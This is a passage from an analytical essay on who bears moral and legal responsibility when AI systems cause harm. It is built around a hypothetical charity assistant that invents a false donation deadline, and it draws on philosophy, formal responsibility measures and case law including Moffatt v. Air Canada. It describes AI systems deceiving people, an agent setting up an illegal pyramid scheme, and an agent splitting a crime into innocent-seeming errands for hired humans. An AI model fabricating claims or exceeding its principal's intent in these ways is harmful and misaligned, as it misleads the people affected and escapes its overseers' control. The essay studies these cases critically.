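Ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for being ignorant. A driver who runs a red light while reading a text message does not know the light is red, but he should have been looking. The charity did not know about the false deadline because nobody read the message, and reading it would have taken a minute.

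| Party | Control | Knowledge | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Over training and release, but not over this campaign | Knows that models make things up, but not that this one would invent a deadline | Only if it skipped reasonable tests or hid a known fault |
| Charity | Could have had someone read the text | Should have known that the text might be false | Probably for carelessness, but not for lying |
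| Volunteer who believes the deadline | Could have declined to phone | Has no reason for doubt | None, unless something in the script should have made her check |
| Volunteer who suspects it is false | Could have asked, or left the deadline out | Knows there is a risk of misleading the donor | Yes, for taking that risk |
| Volunteer who thinks she is rehearsing | Over what she reads, but not over who hears it | Does not know that a donor is listening | None, except perhaps for not reading her briefing |
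| Assistant | Its text responds to instructions, but perhaps not to moral reasons | Has information, but perhaps no grasp of what deceiving someone means | Doubtful |
| Mail program | None | None | None |

It is hardest to say whether the assistant is responsible. If it stops inventing deadlines once the charity forbids this, its output responds to a rule, and a follower of Dennett might call that a weak form of control. But blaming someone usually involves expecting them to understand why the act was wrong, and a program could follow the rule without understanding why inventing deadlines is wrong.

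### Matthias's gap

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) draws on the work of Andreas Matthias to describe how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does when it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. For example, a driver is responsible for where he steers, and the carmaker for brakes it installed badly.

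Matthias argued in 2004 that this rule fails for machines that learn. Such a machine changes its behaviour during use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do. If nobody could predict or control the harmful behaviour, nobody meets the conditions for blame, and neither does the machine. Matthias thought people would have to accept this responsibility gap or stop using such machines, and he did not consider stopping realistic.

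The weak point in the argument is the word "predict". Nobody at the charity could have predicted a Friday deadline, but anyone who has used a language model for long knows that it may state falsehoods. Similarly, the owner of a bad-tempered dog does not know whom it will bite, but he is still to blame if he lets it off the lead in a playground. As the story stands, the charity seems to have been careless in the ordinary sense, because it let a program write to donors and had nobody read the messages.

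We have to change the story to get a real gap in responsibility. Suppose the charity told the assistant never to invent facts, tried it on several hundred appeals, all of which it wrote honestly, and had an employee read a sample of messages every day. Suppose also that the developer tested the model thoroughly and the volunteer had no reason for doubt. If the false deadline still gets through and a donor loses money because of it, everyone involved seems to have an excuse.

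Even the original story leaves a smaller gap in responsibility. If a human fundraiser had made up the deadline, the donor could have blamed him for deceiving her. She can blame the charity only for carelessness, which is a lesser wrong. Unless the volunteer had suspicions, nobody deserves the blame a deceiver would deserve.

### Whether the gap matters

Some philosophers deny that there is a gap, or that it matters. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that our practices of holding responsible are varied enough to cope with such cases, partly because some of them are forward-looking and aim to correct what went wrong. The charity can change the assistant's instructions and return the money without finding anyone at fault. Peter Königs questioned in 2022 whether gaps are a problem. If everyone took reasonable care, it may be true that nobody deserves blame, as when a healthy tree falls on a car. The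 comparison fits the donor's case less well, because people chose to run the assistant and stood to gain from it.

Sven Nyholm gave Matthias a different reply. He accepted that some automated systems exercise a kind of agency, but pointed out that they do so under the supervision of people who set their goals and can stop them. Suppose an adult and a child rob a bank together. The child really does act, but we hold the adult responsible because the robbery was his idea and he told the child what to do throughout. Nyholm thought that people who supervise automated cars and weapons have a similar relation to them.

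The example shows that a second agent need not take responsibility away from the first. It differs from the charity's case because the adult knows that he is directing a robbery. A closer comparison is an adult who sends a child to collect money from the neighbours for a youth club, and the child tells them it is for a sick dog. The adult should apologise and return the money, but he has not swindled anyone. How much blame he deserves depends on whether the child had done this before and whether he was listening. Nobody at the charity was monitoring the assistant when the email went out, so the charity's supervision was little more than the ability to switch it off.

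### Answering without being at fault

Trystan Goetze argued in 2022 that designers have to answer for what their systems do even when the designers are not at fault. He called the relation between designers and their systems "moral entanglement". A parent whose daughter breaks a neighbour's window while he is at work should still apologise and offer to pay. In Goetze's view, computing professionals are bound to their systems closely enough to owe a similar response. This gives the donor somebody to turn to in the version where everyone took care. That person is harder to identify when thousands of people contributed to a general-purpose model and none of them had fundraising in mind.

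Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, place responsibility mainly on whoever sets an AI agent to work. They argue that approving every step of an agent that takes dozens of steps an hour would defeat the purpose of having one, so supervision has to happen largely beforehand. A manager sets the agent's purposes and limits, says when it must consult her, reads the records afterwards and revises her instructions. If harm of a kind she had a duty to guard against still occurs, she must answer for it to the people affected. Baum and colleagues call this strict answerability because it does not depend on fault.

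The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. A manager who could not have foreseen the false deadline had no such opportunity. Maximilian Kiener, one of the paper's authors, replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. The manager had no chance to stop this particular message, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions against false messages in general, which is also a way of responding to the reasons against misleading donors.

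The reply works partly because answerability only requires the manager to explain her conduct. She may offer a justification, arguing that she did nothing wrong, or an excuse, admitting that her instructions fell short but explaining why it would be unfair to blame her. She can be blamed only if she can offer neither. The donor can therefore be sure of an explanation but may still have nobody to blame.

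Under the same framework, who is responsible depends on how the campaign went wrong. If the manager never told the assistant to stick to the facts, or never read its records, the failure was hers. If she gave clear instructions and the assistant's design let it ignore them, the company that provided it is answerable. Both may be answerable at once, because responsibility "is not a pie", as Baum and colleagues put it, and the company's answerability does not reduce the manager's. However, their analysis covers cases where a single person is in charge, not an institution such as the charity.

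### Blame collects on the nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that in highly automated systems a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew mishandled the plane. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, but years of automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

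In the pledge case, the volunteer is the person most likely to end up in this position. The donor heard her voice and may know her name, while the people who set up the assistant are out of sight. To protect itself, the charity could truthfully say that a volunteer had given out wrong information. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people hold a human more responsible when the teammate is an AI, which suggests that the donor might accept this explanation.

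Elish's warning also applies to an obvious remedy, which is for the charity to require an employee to approve every email. If she has 500 to approve before lunch, she can't judge whether any deadline is real, and the main effect is that she can be blamed for the next complaint. Baum and colleagues raise the same worry about oversight that produces records without changing what a system does. An approver is a safeguard only if she has the time and means to check the emails and the authority to reject them.

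### Accountable only in a story

Fisher, in *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*, proposes holding AI agents accountable within an agreed fiction. Children pretending that the living-room floor is lava can truly say that, in the game, anyone who steps off a cushion burns. Fisher treats talk of AI agents similarly. On this view, there are really no such agents and nothing to hold accountable, but developers write a story in which there are, and in that story an agent can be responsible for what it does. Unlike most stories, this one includes statements that people are meant to take as true, such as a chatbot's advice about motorcycle maintenance.

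The proposal is a reply to John Danaher's "ethical behaviourism", the view that something which behaves like a being with moral status should have that status. Fisher objects that behaviour is not enough, because acting well also involves having the right reasons and appropriate feelings, and a system can match the behaviour without either.

Fisher hopes the fiction will fill responsibility gaps. In one example, a patient gets the wrong drug because a psychiatrist followed an AI agent's advice. If everybody had understood from the start that the adviser was a fictional carer, the psychiatrist would have been less inclined to treat it as an oracle, and the psychiatrist and the care system would have taken responsibility for its output. But in this example, real people fill the gap. The fiction helps by reminding them to take responsibility, and a plain rule that the psychiatrist must check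 the advice could do the same.

The donor's case shows the limits of the idea, because she never agreed to a fiction and may not know that an AI system wrote the message. If the charity told her that the assistant was to blame according to the story, she could fairly ask who in the real world would explain what had happened to her money. Fisher accepts that the pretence must be plain to users and must not deceive them, which would rule out sending the donor a fictional fundraiser's claims as news from the charity.

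Leibo and colleagues ask whether it would be useful to treat an AI system as responsible, more than whether it really is. They think it would be useful when no owner can be found, for example because an agent that pays for its own servers is still running after the person who set it up has died. A community could then cut the agent off from its network or seize its funds. These measures might deter other systems or stop the harm, and neither purpose requires that the agent deserve to suffer. The pledge assistant has a known owner, so the case for treating it this way is much weaker.

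### Degrees of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, both computer scientists, devised a way to measure how responsible a factor is for an outcome, rather than just whether it is responsible. They mean causal responsibility, so their measure applies to both people and programs.

Their starting point is that the usual test for a cause fails when several things would each have been enough. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, changing any single vote makes no difference, so by that test no vote caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore allow other facts to change first. Let k be the smallest number of other changes after which the outcome depends on the factor in question. The factor's degree of responsibility is then

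1/(1 + k).

In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before a given vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each vote scores 1/6. In a 6–5 election, every winning vote is already decisive and scores 1. Anything that is not a cause scores 0.

For the pledge case, let each of four variables be 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not: the assistant invents the deadline, the volunteer passes it on, the mail program passes it on, and the donor is misled. The call and the email contain the deadline only if the assistant has invented it. The donor is misled if at least one of them reaches her:

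call = deadline

email = deadline

misled = max(call, email)

Without the invented deadline, neither message would mislead anyone. No other change is needed, so k is 0 and the deadline's score is 1/(1 + 0) = 1. Without the call, the email would still mislead the donor. If the email had not gone out, whether she was misled would depend on the call. That is one change, so k is 1 and the call's score is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The email scores 1/2 by the same reasoning.

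These scores add up to 2, so they cannot be shares of a whole. The eleven votes in the one-sided election add up to 11/6, and the six winning votes in the close one add up to 6. A score measures how close a factor came to being decisive, not how much of the outcome is due to it.

Dividing responsibility into shares requires another method. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) uses the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide the proceeds of cooperation. Calculating it means listing every order in which the factors could be added and counting how often each factor completes a set sufficient for the outcome. The deadline, the call and the email can be added in six orders. The deadline completes the set in four of them, and the call and the email in one each.

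| Factor | Other changes needed (k) | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented deadline | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Volunteer's call | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Mail program's email | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Total | – | 2 | 1 |

Both methods give the highest score to the deadline the assistant invented, but the assistant may be unable to deserve any blame. The mail program certainly can't deserve any, yet it scores the same as the volunteer. Her score is 1/2 whether she believed the deadline, doubted it or thought she was rehearsing. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and say that moral questions also depend on what else a person could have done.

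A score of 1 is also easy to get. The charity's decision to use the assistant scores 1, because without it there would have been no invented deadline. So does its failure to have anyone check the text before it went to the volunteer and the mail program, if a check would have caught the falsehood. The charity can be blamed for that failure, but only because we already had reasons, independent of the score, to think it should have checked.

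The scores also depend on the causal model. Suppose the donor had promised her gift during the call and only then opened the email. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case: Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. A model that includes the timing gives Suzy's throw 1/2 and Billy's 0, so the call would keep its score and the email's would fall to 0. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers this dependence a merit because people then have to argue openly about which model fits the facts.

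Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected her act to have, given what she knew beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The man with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

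This measure does separate the three volunteers. The one who is certain that the deadline is real expects to mislead nobody, so her degree of blame is 0. The one who thinks she is rehearsing also gets 0, unless we judge her by what she ought to have known, which Halpern says may matter more in legal arguments. Suppose the suspicious volunteer thinks it 40 per cent likely that the deadline is false and knows nothing about the email. As far as she knows, her call will be decisive if the deadline is false, so her degree of blame is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

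If she knows that the same text is also going out by email, the figure falls to 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2. That is hard to accept as a measure of moral blame, because she is taking the same risk with the truth, and it is a poor excuse that someone else was going to mislead the same person. The figure measures only what she could expect her call to change, which is part of what we blame people for.

### The Accountability Horizon

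Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that, beyond a certain level of AI autonomy, no acceptable way of assigning responsibility exists. Their theorem concerns groups of people and AI agents that affect one another. It assumes that responsibility comes in shares, and it lays down four requirements for any assignment of them:

1. An agent gets a share only if it had a causal effect on the outcome.
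2. No agent's share exceeds the probability that it could have given the outcome when it acted.
3. At least one agent gets a share above some minimum.
4. The shares add up to 1.

One measure of an AI agent's autonomy multiplies two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the second is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. An agent that scores 0.30 on the first and 0.85 on the second has an autonomy of 0.255.

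The theorem applies only where a loop contains at least one person and one AI agent, as when a doctor's response to a program's advice changes the program's next advice. The smallest such loop has n members, and L is the autonomy of the least autonomous AI agent in any such loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member of the smallest loop can foresee its joint result with a probability above 1 − L, because part of what the AI agents do is hidden from everybody else. The second requirement then limits each member's share to 1 − L, so together they can bear at most n(1 − L). The first requirement prevents anybody outside the loop from bearing any of it. The shares therefore cannot add up to 1 if n(1 − L) is less than 1, which happens when L is greater than 1 − 1/n. Tibebu and Shemtaga call this limit the accountability horizon.

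With three members, the limit on L is 2/3. If L is 0.7, the members can bear at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 of the responsibility, which leaves a tenth unassigned. Tibebu and Shemtaga add that audits and oversight boards cannot fix this while autonomy stays the same.

The arithmetic is correct, but the limit on foresight does not follow from the paper's premises. Someone can predict an outcome without being able to predict what an agent will do. Suppose 95 per cent of donors give after a phone call, whatever the script says. The volunteer may have no idea what the assistant will write next, but she can still be 95 per cent sure of a gift. A proof in the paper's appendix includes the outcome's general likelihood as a separate term, but the main argument omits it. When that term is included, members of a loop may foresee a common outcome well enough for their shares to reach 1, however autonomous the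 AI agents are.

Even if this were repaired, the theorem would barely apply to the pledge case. The mail program sends nothing back to the assistant, so those two don't form a loop. The assistant and the volunteer do form one if the assistant rewrites its script whenever the volunteer objects, and because that loop has two members, the limit is 1/2. But the theorem also requires an outcome that nobody outside the loop can affect, and the charity affects the donor's loss by setting the target and choosing to run the assistant. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that every loop produces such an outcome, but they overlook that somebody outside a loop can influence what its members do, as a charity does when it gives them instructions.

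One can also reject the fourth requirement. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend it partly by citing a legal rule that makes each of several wrongdoers liable for the whole harm. That rule seems to count against them, because the wrongdoers' shares would then add up to more than 1. If the manager and the developer can both be fully answerable, as Baum and colleagues hold, there is no fixed total to divide between them. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves point out that the impossibility disappears if responsibility can belong to the group as a whole.

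Meeting all four requirements would not close Matthias's gap either. Because the requirements allow AI agents to hold shares of responsibility, an assignment could meet them while giving the assistant 60 per cent, leaving the donor with nobody to hold to account for most of her loss. Tibebu and Shemtaga also tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found no exceptions, but they acknowledge that this shows only that the model is internally consistent. The program calculated the missing responsibility from the theorem's own formula, so it could hardly have found an exception.

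### Nobody responsible, or too many

In an older line of formal work, an agent is responsible for a bad outcome if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. This definition does not divide responsibility into shares. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) call it a gap when a bad outcome occurs and no agent meets this condition, and diffusion when more than one does. They take the condition from a principle that Frankfurt described but rejected, and they apply it strictly by requiring that the agent could have guaranteed prevention.

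One of their examples is two factories on a river. If the fish die only when both factories pollute, each could have saved them by not polluting, so both are responsible, which is a case of diffusion. If either factory's waste is enough to kill the fish and the factories decide at the same time, neither could have guaranteed that the fish would live, so neither is responsible even if both pollute.

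The two messages to the donor are like the waste in the second example. The volunteer and an employee who controls the mailing list might each decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to pass on a deadline they both suspect is false. Either message would be enough to mislead the donor, so neither person could guarantee that this wouldn't happen. By this definition neither is responsible, which is a reason to doubt that the definition captures moral responsibility. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each of them a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

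Responsibility can be easier to assign when decisions are made in a known order. Suppose the employee decides first and the volunteer knows what he decided. If he holds the email back and she phones anyway, she alone is responsible, because she could have prevented the harm. If he sends it, the donor will be misled whatever she does, and there is a responsibility gap again. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) addresses this case with second-order responsibility, which is responsibility for nobody being responsible. It builds on work by Shi, who introduced higher-order gaps in a more general setting in 2024. The employee bears second-order responsibility because, if he had held the email back, anyone who then misled the donor would have been responsible for doing so.

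Jiang and Naumov prove that this process always ends when n agents each act once, in a fixed order and knowing all earlier choices. Whenever things go wrong, at least one agent is responsible at the nth level or lower. The pledge case does not obviously meet these conditions. The volunteer did not know about the email, and in two of her three versions she did not know that anything was wrong. With two agents, it is easy to work out by hand who is responsible, but Jiang and Naumov also prove that checking whether a large arrangement is free of gaps or diffusion is computationally very hard.

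If we include the charity and the assistant, which act before anyone passes on a message, both count as responsible. The charity could have prevented the harm by not running the assistant. The assistant could then have prevented it by writing an honest script, assuming that the recipients would have added nothing false. The case therefore has diffusion of responsibility instead of a responsibility gap. The formal definition treats people and programs alike, but Jiang and Naumov suggest in a footnote that, for now, responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers.

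Jiang and Naumov regard diffusion of responsibility as a defect, because each party can point to another in what they call a "circle of blame". Baum and colleagues treat having several fully answerable parties as an organisational problem, solved by deciding who must answer first. The donor is better off with two parties who owe her an explanation than with none, as long as neither can meet that obligation just by naming the other. The charity could arrange this by telling donors in advance whom to contact about an appeal, and giving that person access to the assistant's records and the authority to return a gift.

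## How the law assigns responsibility

Courts have to decide cases even when no one has settled who deserves blame. Many legal rules treat conduct as intentional because of how it looked or what it was likely to cause, and judges can apply some of these rules to software without deciding whether it has a mind. The rules differ from place to place, and most of the examples here come from the United States and England.

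### Intent judged from outside

In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), the owner of a Virginia farm signed an agreement to sell it and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and behaviour would have led a reasonable person to think he was serious. Under this approach, known as objective assent, people enter a contract if they reasonably appear to agree to it, whatever they privately think.

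US statutes extend the approach to software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most states have adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form contracts even when no person reviews the deal. Gervais and Nay explain that the decision to use such a system for business counts as the intent needed to form a contract. If the pledge assistant offered two tickets to a gala dinner for the price of one and a donor accepted, the charity would probably have to honour the offer, even though nobody there had thought of the offer themselves.

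A related rule, apparent authority, covers agents who exceed their permission. In this branch of law, an agent acts on behalf of another party, the principal, and under the principal's control. If the principal leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has permission, the agent's acts bind the principal even if the agent had none. The rule also covers false statements. The charity had the volunteer phone donors in its name, so it would have difficulty arguing to the donor that the volunteer had no permission to mention a deadline.

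It is less clear that a program can be an agent in this sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, describes programs as instruments of the people who use them. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) points out that the *Restatement* qualifies this with "at present", and that legal scholars disagree about it. If the assistant is only an instrument, the email is the charity's own statement, and the donor doesn't need the rule about apparent authority.

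In the law of torts, which covers compensation for wrongs other than broken contracts, a person intends a result if they know it is substantially certain to follow. *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955) concerned a five-year-old boy who moved a chair just before a woman sat down. The court held that he could be liable if he knew she was about to sit where the chair had been, even if he did not want to hurt her. The tort definition of intention is broader than Ward and colleagues' definition, which excludes harm that someone merely foresees. It still would not cover the charity, whose staff were not substantially certain that any donor would hear something false.

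Companies can commit crimes that require intent, although they have no minds. In 1909, the US Supreme Court allowed courts to attribute an employee's intent to the employer. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, an appeals court added together what different employees knew and treated the total as the bank's knowledge.

Gervais and Nay see these rules as precedents for AI, but in the corporate cases a person had the intent or at least part of the knowledge. Nobody at the charity meant to deceive donors, so there is no intent to attribute to it. If one employee knew that the assistant made things up and another knew that the sponsor had set no deadline, the law might combine their knowledge and treat the charity as having known about the falsehood, but the charity still would not have intended it.

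### Attribution without personhood

Gervais and Nay propose separating three questions. Status concerns whether an AI system is a legal person, with rights and duties. Attribution concerns whose conduct something counts as, and whether it counts as intentional. Governance concerns arrangements such as regulation, insurance and compensation funds. A court can attribute the false deadline to the charity without treating the assistant as a legal person. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) notes that Idaho and Utah have ruled out personhood for AI by statute. These statutes do not stop the states' courts from holding a company liable for what its software does.

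For attribution, Gervais and Nay suggest that courts weigh five factors.

| Factor | Question | Pledge assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | Did the system choose means that nobody had specified? | Yes, it invented the deadline |
| Goal persistence | Does it keep to an objective and adapt when something gets in the way? | Unknown until someone tests it |
| Inducement of reliance | Did its design lead people to trust it? | Donors trusted the charity's name more than the assistant |
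| Opacity | Is its behaviour hard to explain or reconstruct? | Staff can read the message but may not be able to find out what produced it |
| Deployment context | Are the stakes high or the people vulnerable? | Usually not, though some donors may be frail or confused |

Only autonomy and persistence look like evidence of intention. The other factors are mostly reasons to protect the people affected or not to demand proof that they cannot obtain. Gervais and Nay accept that the same conduct could count as intentional in a tort case but not in a criminal one. They assign no weights to the factors, so two judges could agree on every answer in the table and still disagree about whether the assistant's conduct was intentional.

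One objection is that treating a system's conduct as intentional effectively makes the system a legal person. Gervais and Nay reply that personhood would affect many areas of law at once, whereas attributing intent serves one purpose at a time and leaves a human being or a company responsible. They cite *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which a US appeals court treated the recommendations of TikTok's algorithm as the company's own expressive activity, and the algorithm did not become a party to the case.

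This answers the objection about personhood but not a worry about fairness. If the court attributes only the statement to the charity, the donor can argue that the charity was careless. If the court also attributes an intention to deceive, it treats a careless charity as a fraudulent one, and the charity may face much harsher consequences even though none of its staff tried to deceive anybody. Gervais and Nay avoid this problem in criminal law, where they would look for guilt only in people's own decisions to build and use the system.

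Mukherjee and Chang use a system's behaviour mainly as evidence about the people behind it. They propose examining its goal-directedness as a stand-in for intent, its predictions as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety features as a stand-in for the standard of care. They then map these on a causal graph connecting the system to its developers, the companies that adapted or deployed it, and its users. In one example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system launches further agents that copy protected material. A program cannot be a defendant, and the user asked for nothing unlawful, so they use the graph to find which human choices led to the copying.

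They compare this with Roman law, under which slaves were not legal persons but could trade with a fund that their master let them manage. The master was fully liable for deals he had ordered, but liable only up to the fund's value for other deals connected with it. A court could similarly distinguish between a deadline that the charity had requested and one that the assistant invented while pursuing a general target.

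Safety features provide the easiest evidence to use, because people choose them. If the developer offered a setting that blocked unsupported claims and the charity switched it off, that choice is evidence about the charity. Foresight is harder to trace to a person. The assistant may have represented how donors would react to a deadline, but this does not show that anybody at the charity foresaw that reaction. A court would still need separate evidence of what the staff knew.

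### Liability for risky agents

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin assume that AI programs have no intentions but create risks. They say the law can either ascribe intentions to such things or hold their behaviour to an outside standard, usually reasonableness. They add that nobody should owe less care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one. By that principle, if the charity would have checked a new human fundraiser's claims, it should have checked the assistant's.

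Applying the law of agency to AI without adjustment could instead let operators escape liability by failing to control their programs. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Matthew Oliver, who argues that a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control the principal has. The more autonomous a program is, the less likely its operator is to be liable. The charity could then argue that it is less responsible for the email because it let the assistant send it unsupervised.

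How serious this danger is depends on what counts as control. US employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, but usually not for wrongs committed by independent contractors. The main difference is whether the employer has the right to control how the work is done. The charity could change the assistant's instructions or switch it off at any time, and keeps that right even if it never uses it. Gervais and Nay therefore argue that delegating more discretion shifts risk towards the principal. Oliver's worry still applies to systems that their operators cannot control.

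Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt also quotes, sees a more basic problem with applying agency law, which presumes that the AI system itself bears some underlying responsibility. If software cannot commit a wrong, its operator may have no wrong to answer for.

The donor can avoid this problem by suing the charity for its own carelessness. Under the *Restatement*, principals are liable for harm caused by negligently selecting, training or supervising an agent, and Kolt suggests a comparable rule for AI. This liability covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that the limit suits systems whose behaviour is so hard to predict. Whether the donor's harm was foreseeable depends largely on whether a court asks about false statements in general or about this particular deadline.

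Kolt proposes allocating liability by each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources for repairing it. The charity, the developer and the volunteer each had some chance to prevent the donor's loss, but the developer probably has the most money and the volunteer the least. This test makes the donor more likely to be compensated, though a rich company might pay for a harm it contributed little to.

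Under the *Restatement*, agents with special skills must take more care, so a comparable rule for AI would hold a purpose-built fundraising assistant to a higher standard than a general chatbot. Kolt warns that large developers might then avoid building specialised systems and leave the work to smaller companies whose systems are less safe.

### The person in between

In a sixteenth-century English case, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. Unaware of the poison, she gave some to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder and his wife was not. Lawyers use the term "innocent agent" for someone who, like her, performs the harmful act without the state of mind that the crime requires. The law treats the act as that of whoever used the innocent agent. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, uses this case to analyse what might happen when AI agents hire people.

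If a human fundraiser had made up the deadline and given the script to the volunteer who believed it, he would be deceiving donors through her, and she would be his innocent agent.

At the other extreme, a second person freely and deliberately brings about a harm, knowing what she is doing. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959) explains that her act normally breaks the chain of causation from the first person. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man supplied a syringe of heroin to another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords held that the supplier was not guilty of manslaughter, because an informed adult had freely chosen to take the drug.

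A break in the chain of causation does not clear everyone who acted earlier. Someone who encourages a crime can be guilty as an accessory without having caused it. Krook cites an English case in which a court held that even saying "oh goody" to a man who announces that he will kill the speaker's wife would be enough encouragement. Krook suggests that a person who had written the chatbot's replies to Chail would probably have been guilty as an accessory. An accessory must also intend to help or encourage, and the chatbot's text cannot establish that intent.

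People can also have a duty to guard against what others freely do. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a customer's house unlocked, and an English court made him pay for what a thief took. A charity with a duty to check its appeals might likewise be liable for a volunteer's deliberate lie.

### When the instigator is software

Innocent agency requires a guilty person who acts through an innocent one. An AI system can be the instrument. Gervais and Nay accept that someone who uses a simple AI system to commit a crime may be guilty in the same way as someone who uses a child. But under current law the system cannot be the guilty party, so if it appears to be the instigator, we have to look for a person further back.

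Krook describes how this could happen when AI agents hire people through online job platforms. On RentAHuman, one such platform, an AI agent advertised for somebody to meet its user at the door of a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. An agent could divide a crime into errands that each look as harmless as this one, so that no one who ran an errand would know what it was for.

If the user had asked for the crime, the user would be responsible, rather than the hired people or the software. The case is difficult when the user asks only for money and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. In Krook's analysis, there may then be nobody to convict, because the user and the developer intended no crime, the agent is not a legal person, and the people it hired are liable only if they knew enough.

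Users can still be criminally responsible for harm they did not intend, because many crimes do not require intent. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential draft of criminal law for US states, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Gervais and Nay argue that users will find it harder to claim they were unaware of the risk as evidence accumulates that AI agents bluff and pursue goals persistently. However, recklessness requires actual awareness, and the staff of a small charity may not have read such research. Failing to recognise a risk that a reasonable person would have known about is negligence, which is often not enough for a crime.

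Krook would close the gap by making users and hired people liable without proof of fault (strict liability) for risks that are common knowledge. This would remove much of the protection that innocent agency gives hired people. Someone who delivers a parcel for an AI agent usually knows less about the plan than anyone else involved, and would be easy to punish. The proposal is easier to defend for users, who choose the goal and can decline to use the system.

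### The volunteer's three versions

The volunteer who believes in the deadline has the state of mind of an innocent agent, but no guilty person acted through her. The assistant cannot be guilty, and nobody at the charity knew about the deadline. Her call does not break the chain of causation, because she did not know the deadline was false, so the donor can still trace the loss through her to the charity's decision to use the script without checking it.

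The volunteer who thinks she is rehearsing is also innocent. She reads the script on purpose, but she does not deliberately say anything to a donor. She would be like an actor whose colleague secretly replaced a stage pistol with a real one, except that nobody tricked her.

The wording of the law matters for the volunteer who has suspicions. In England, the Fraud Act 2006 covers someone who dishonestly makes a false statement to gain money for herself or another, knowing that it "is, or might be, untrue or misleading". A suspicion can be enough, though a court would also have to find her dishonest. Under the Model Penal Code's stricter rule, people count as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it is true, unless they actually believe otherwise. If she thinks it 40 per cent likely that the deadline is false, she probably does not know that it is false under this rule.

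| Recipient | Innocent agent? | Does the act break the chain of causation? |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer who believes the deadline | Yes in her state of mind, but with no guilty person behind her | No, she is not informed |
| Volunteer who suspects it is false | Doubtful, and she may be guilty herself | Perhaps, if she knows enough and means to mislead |
| Volunteer who thinks she is rehearsing | Yes in her state of mind, but again with nobody behind her | No, she does not mean to speak to a donor |
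| Mail program | No, it is an instrument and not a person | No, it makes no free choice |

The assistant's invention of the deadline might break the chain of causation between the charity and the loss if a court regarded the assistant as a free and informed agent. But Hart and Honoré's rule concerns human choices, so software that is not a person does not fit it. A freak event can also break the chain, but a language model's false statement is not unusual enough to be a good example.

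By contrast, Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that whoever accepts an output is responsible for acting on it, because they were free to refuse it. This principle comes from Promise Theory, a way of modelling cooperation between independent parties, rather than from law. On this view, the AI agent is responsible for accepting what a language model returns, and the user has the final responsibility for using the service.

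The principle is reasonable for a maintainer who can inspect code before accepting it. It is much less fair to the believing volunteer, whom the doctrine of innocent agency would excuse. Applied without exceptions, it would make even the donor responsible for her own loss, since she was the last to accept the message. Burgess allows negligent policies, including policies about what to offer, to shift the balance of blame. The charity could then share the blame, but judging negligence requires a standard of care, which the freedom to refuse does not provide.

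### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A Canadian tribunal considered a similar argument in 2024. After a grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page stating the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt booked a ticket, flew and then applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused.

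The tribunal found that this was negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and gave false information that Moffatt reasonably relied on. Moffatt did not have to show that the airline or the chatbot intended to mislead. The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

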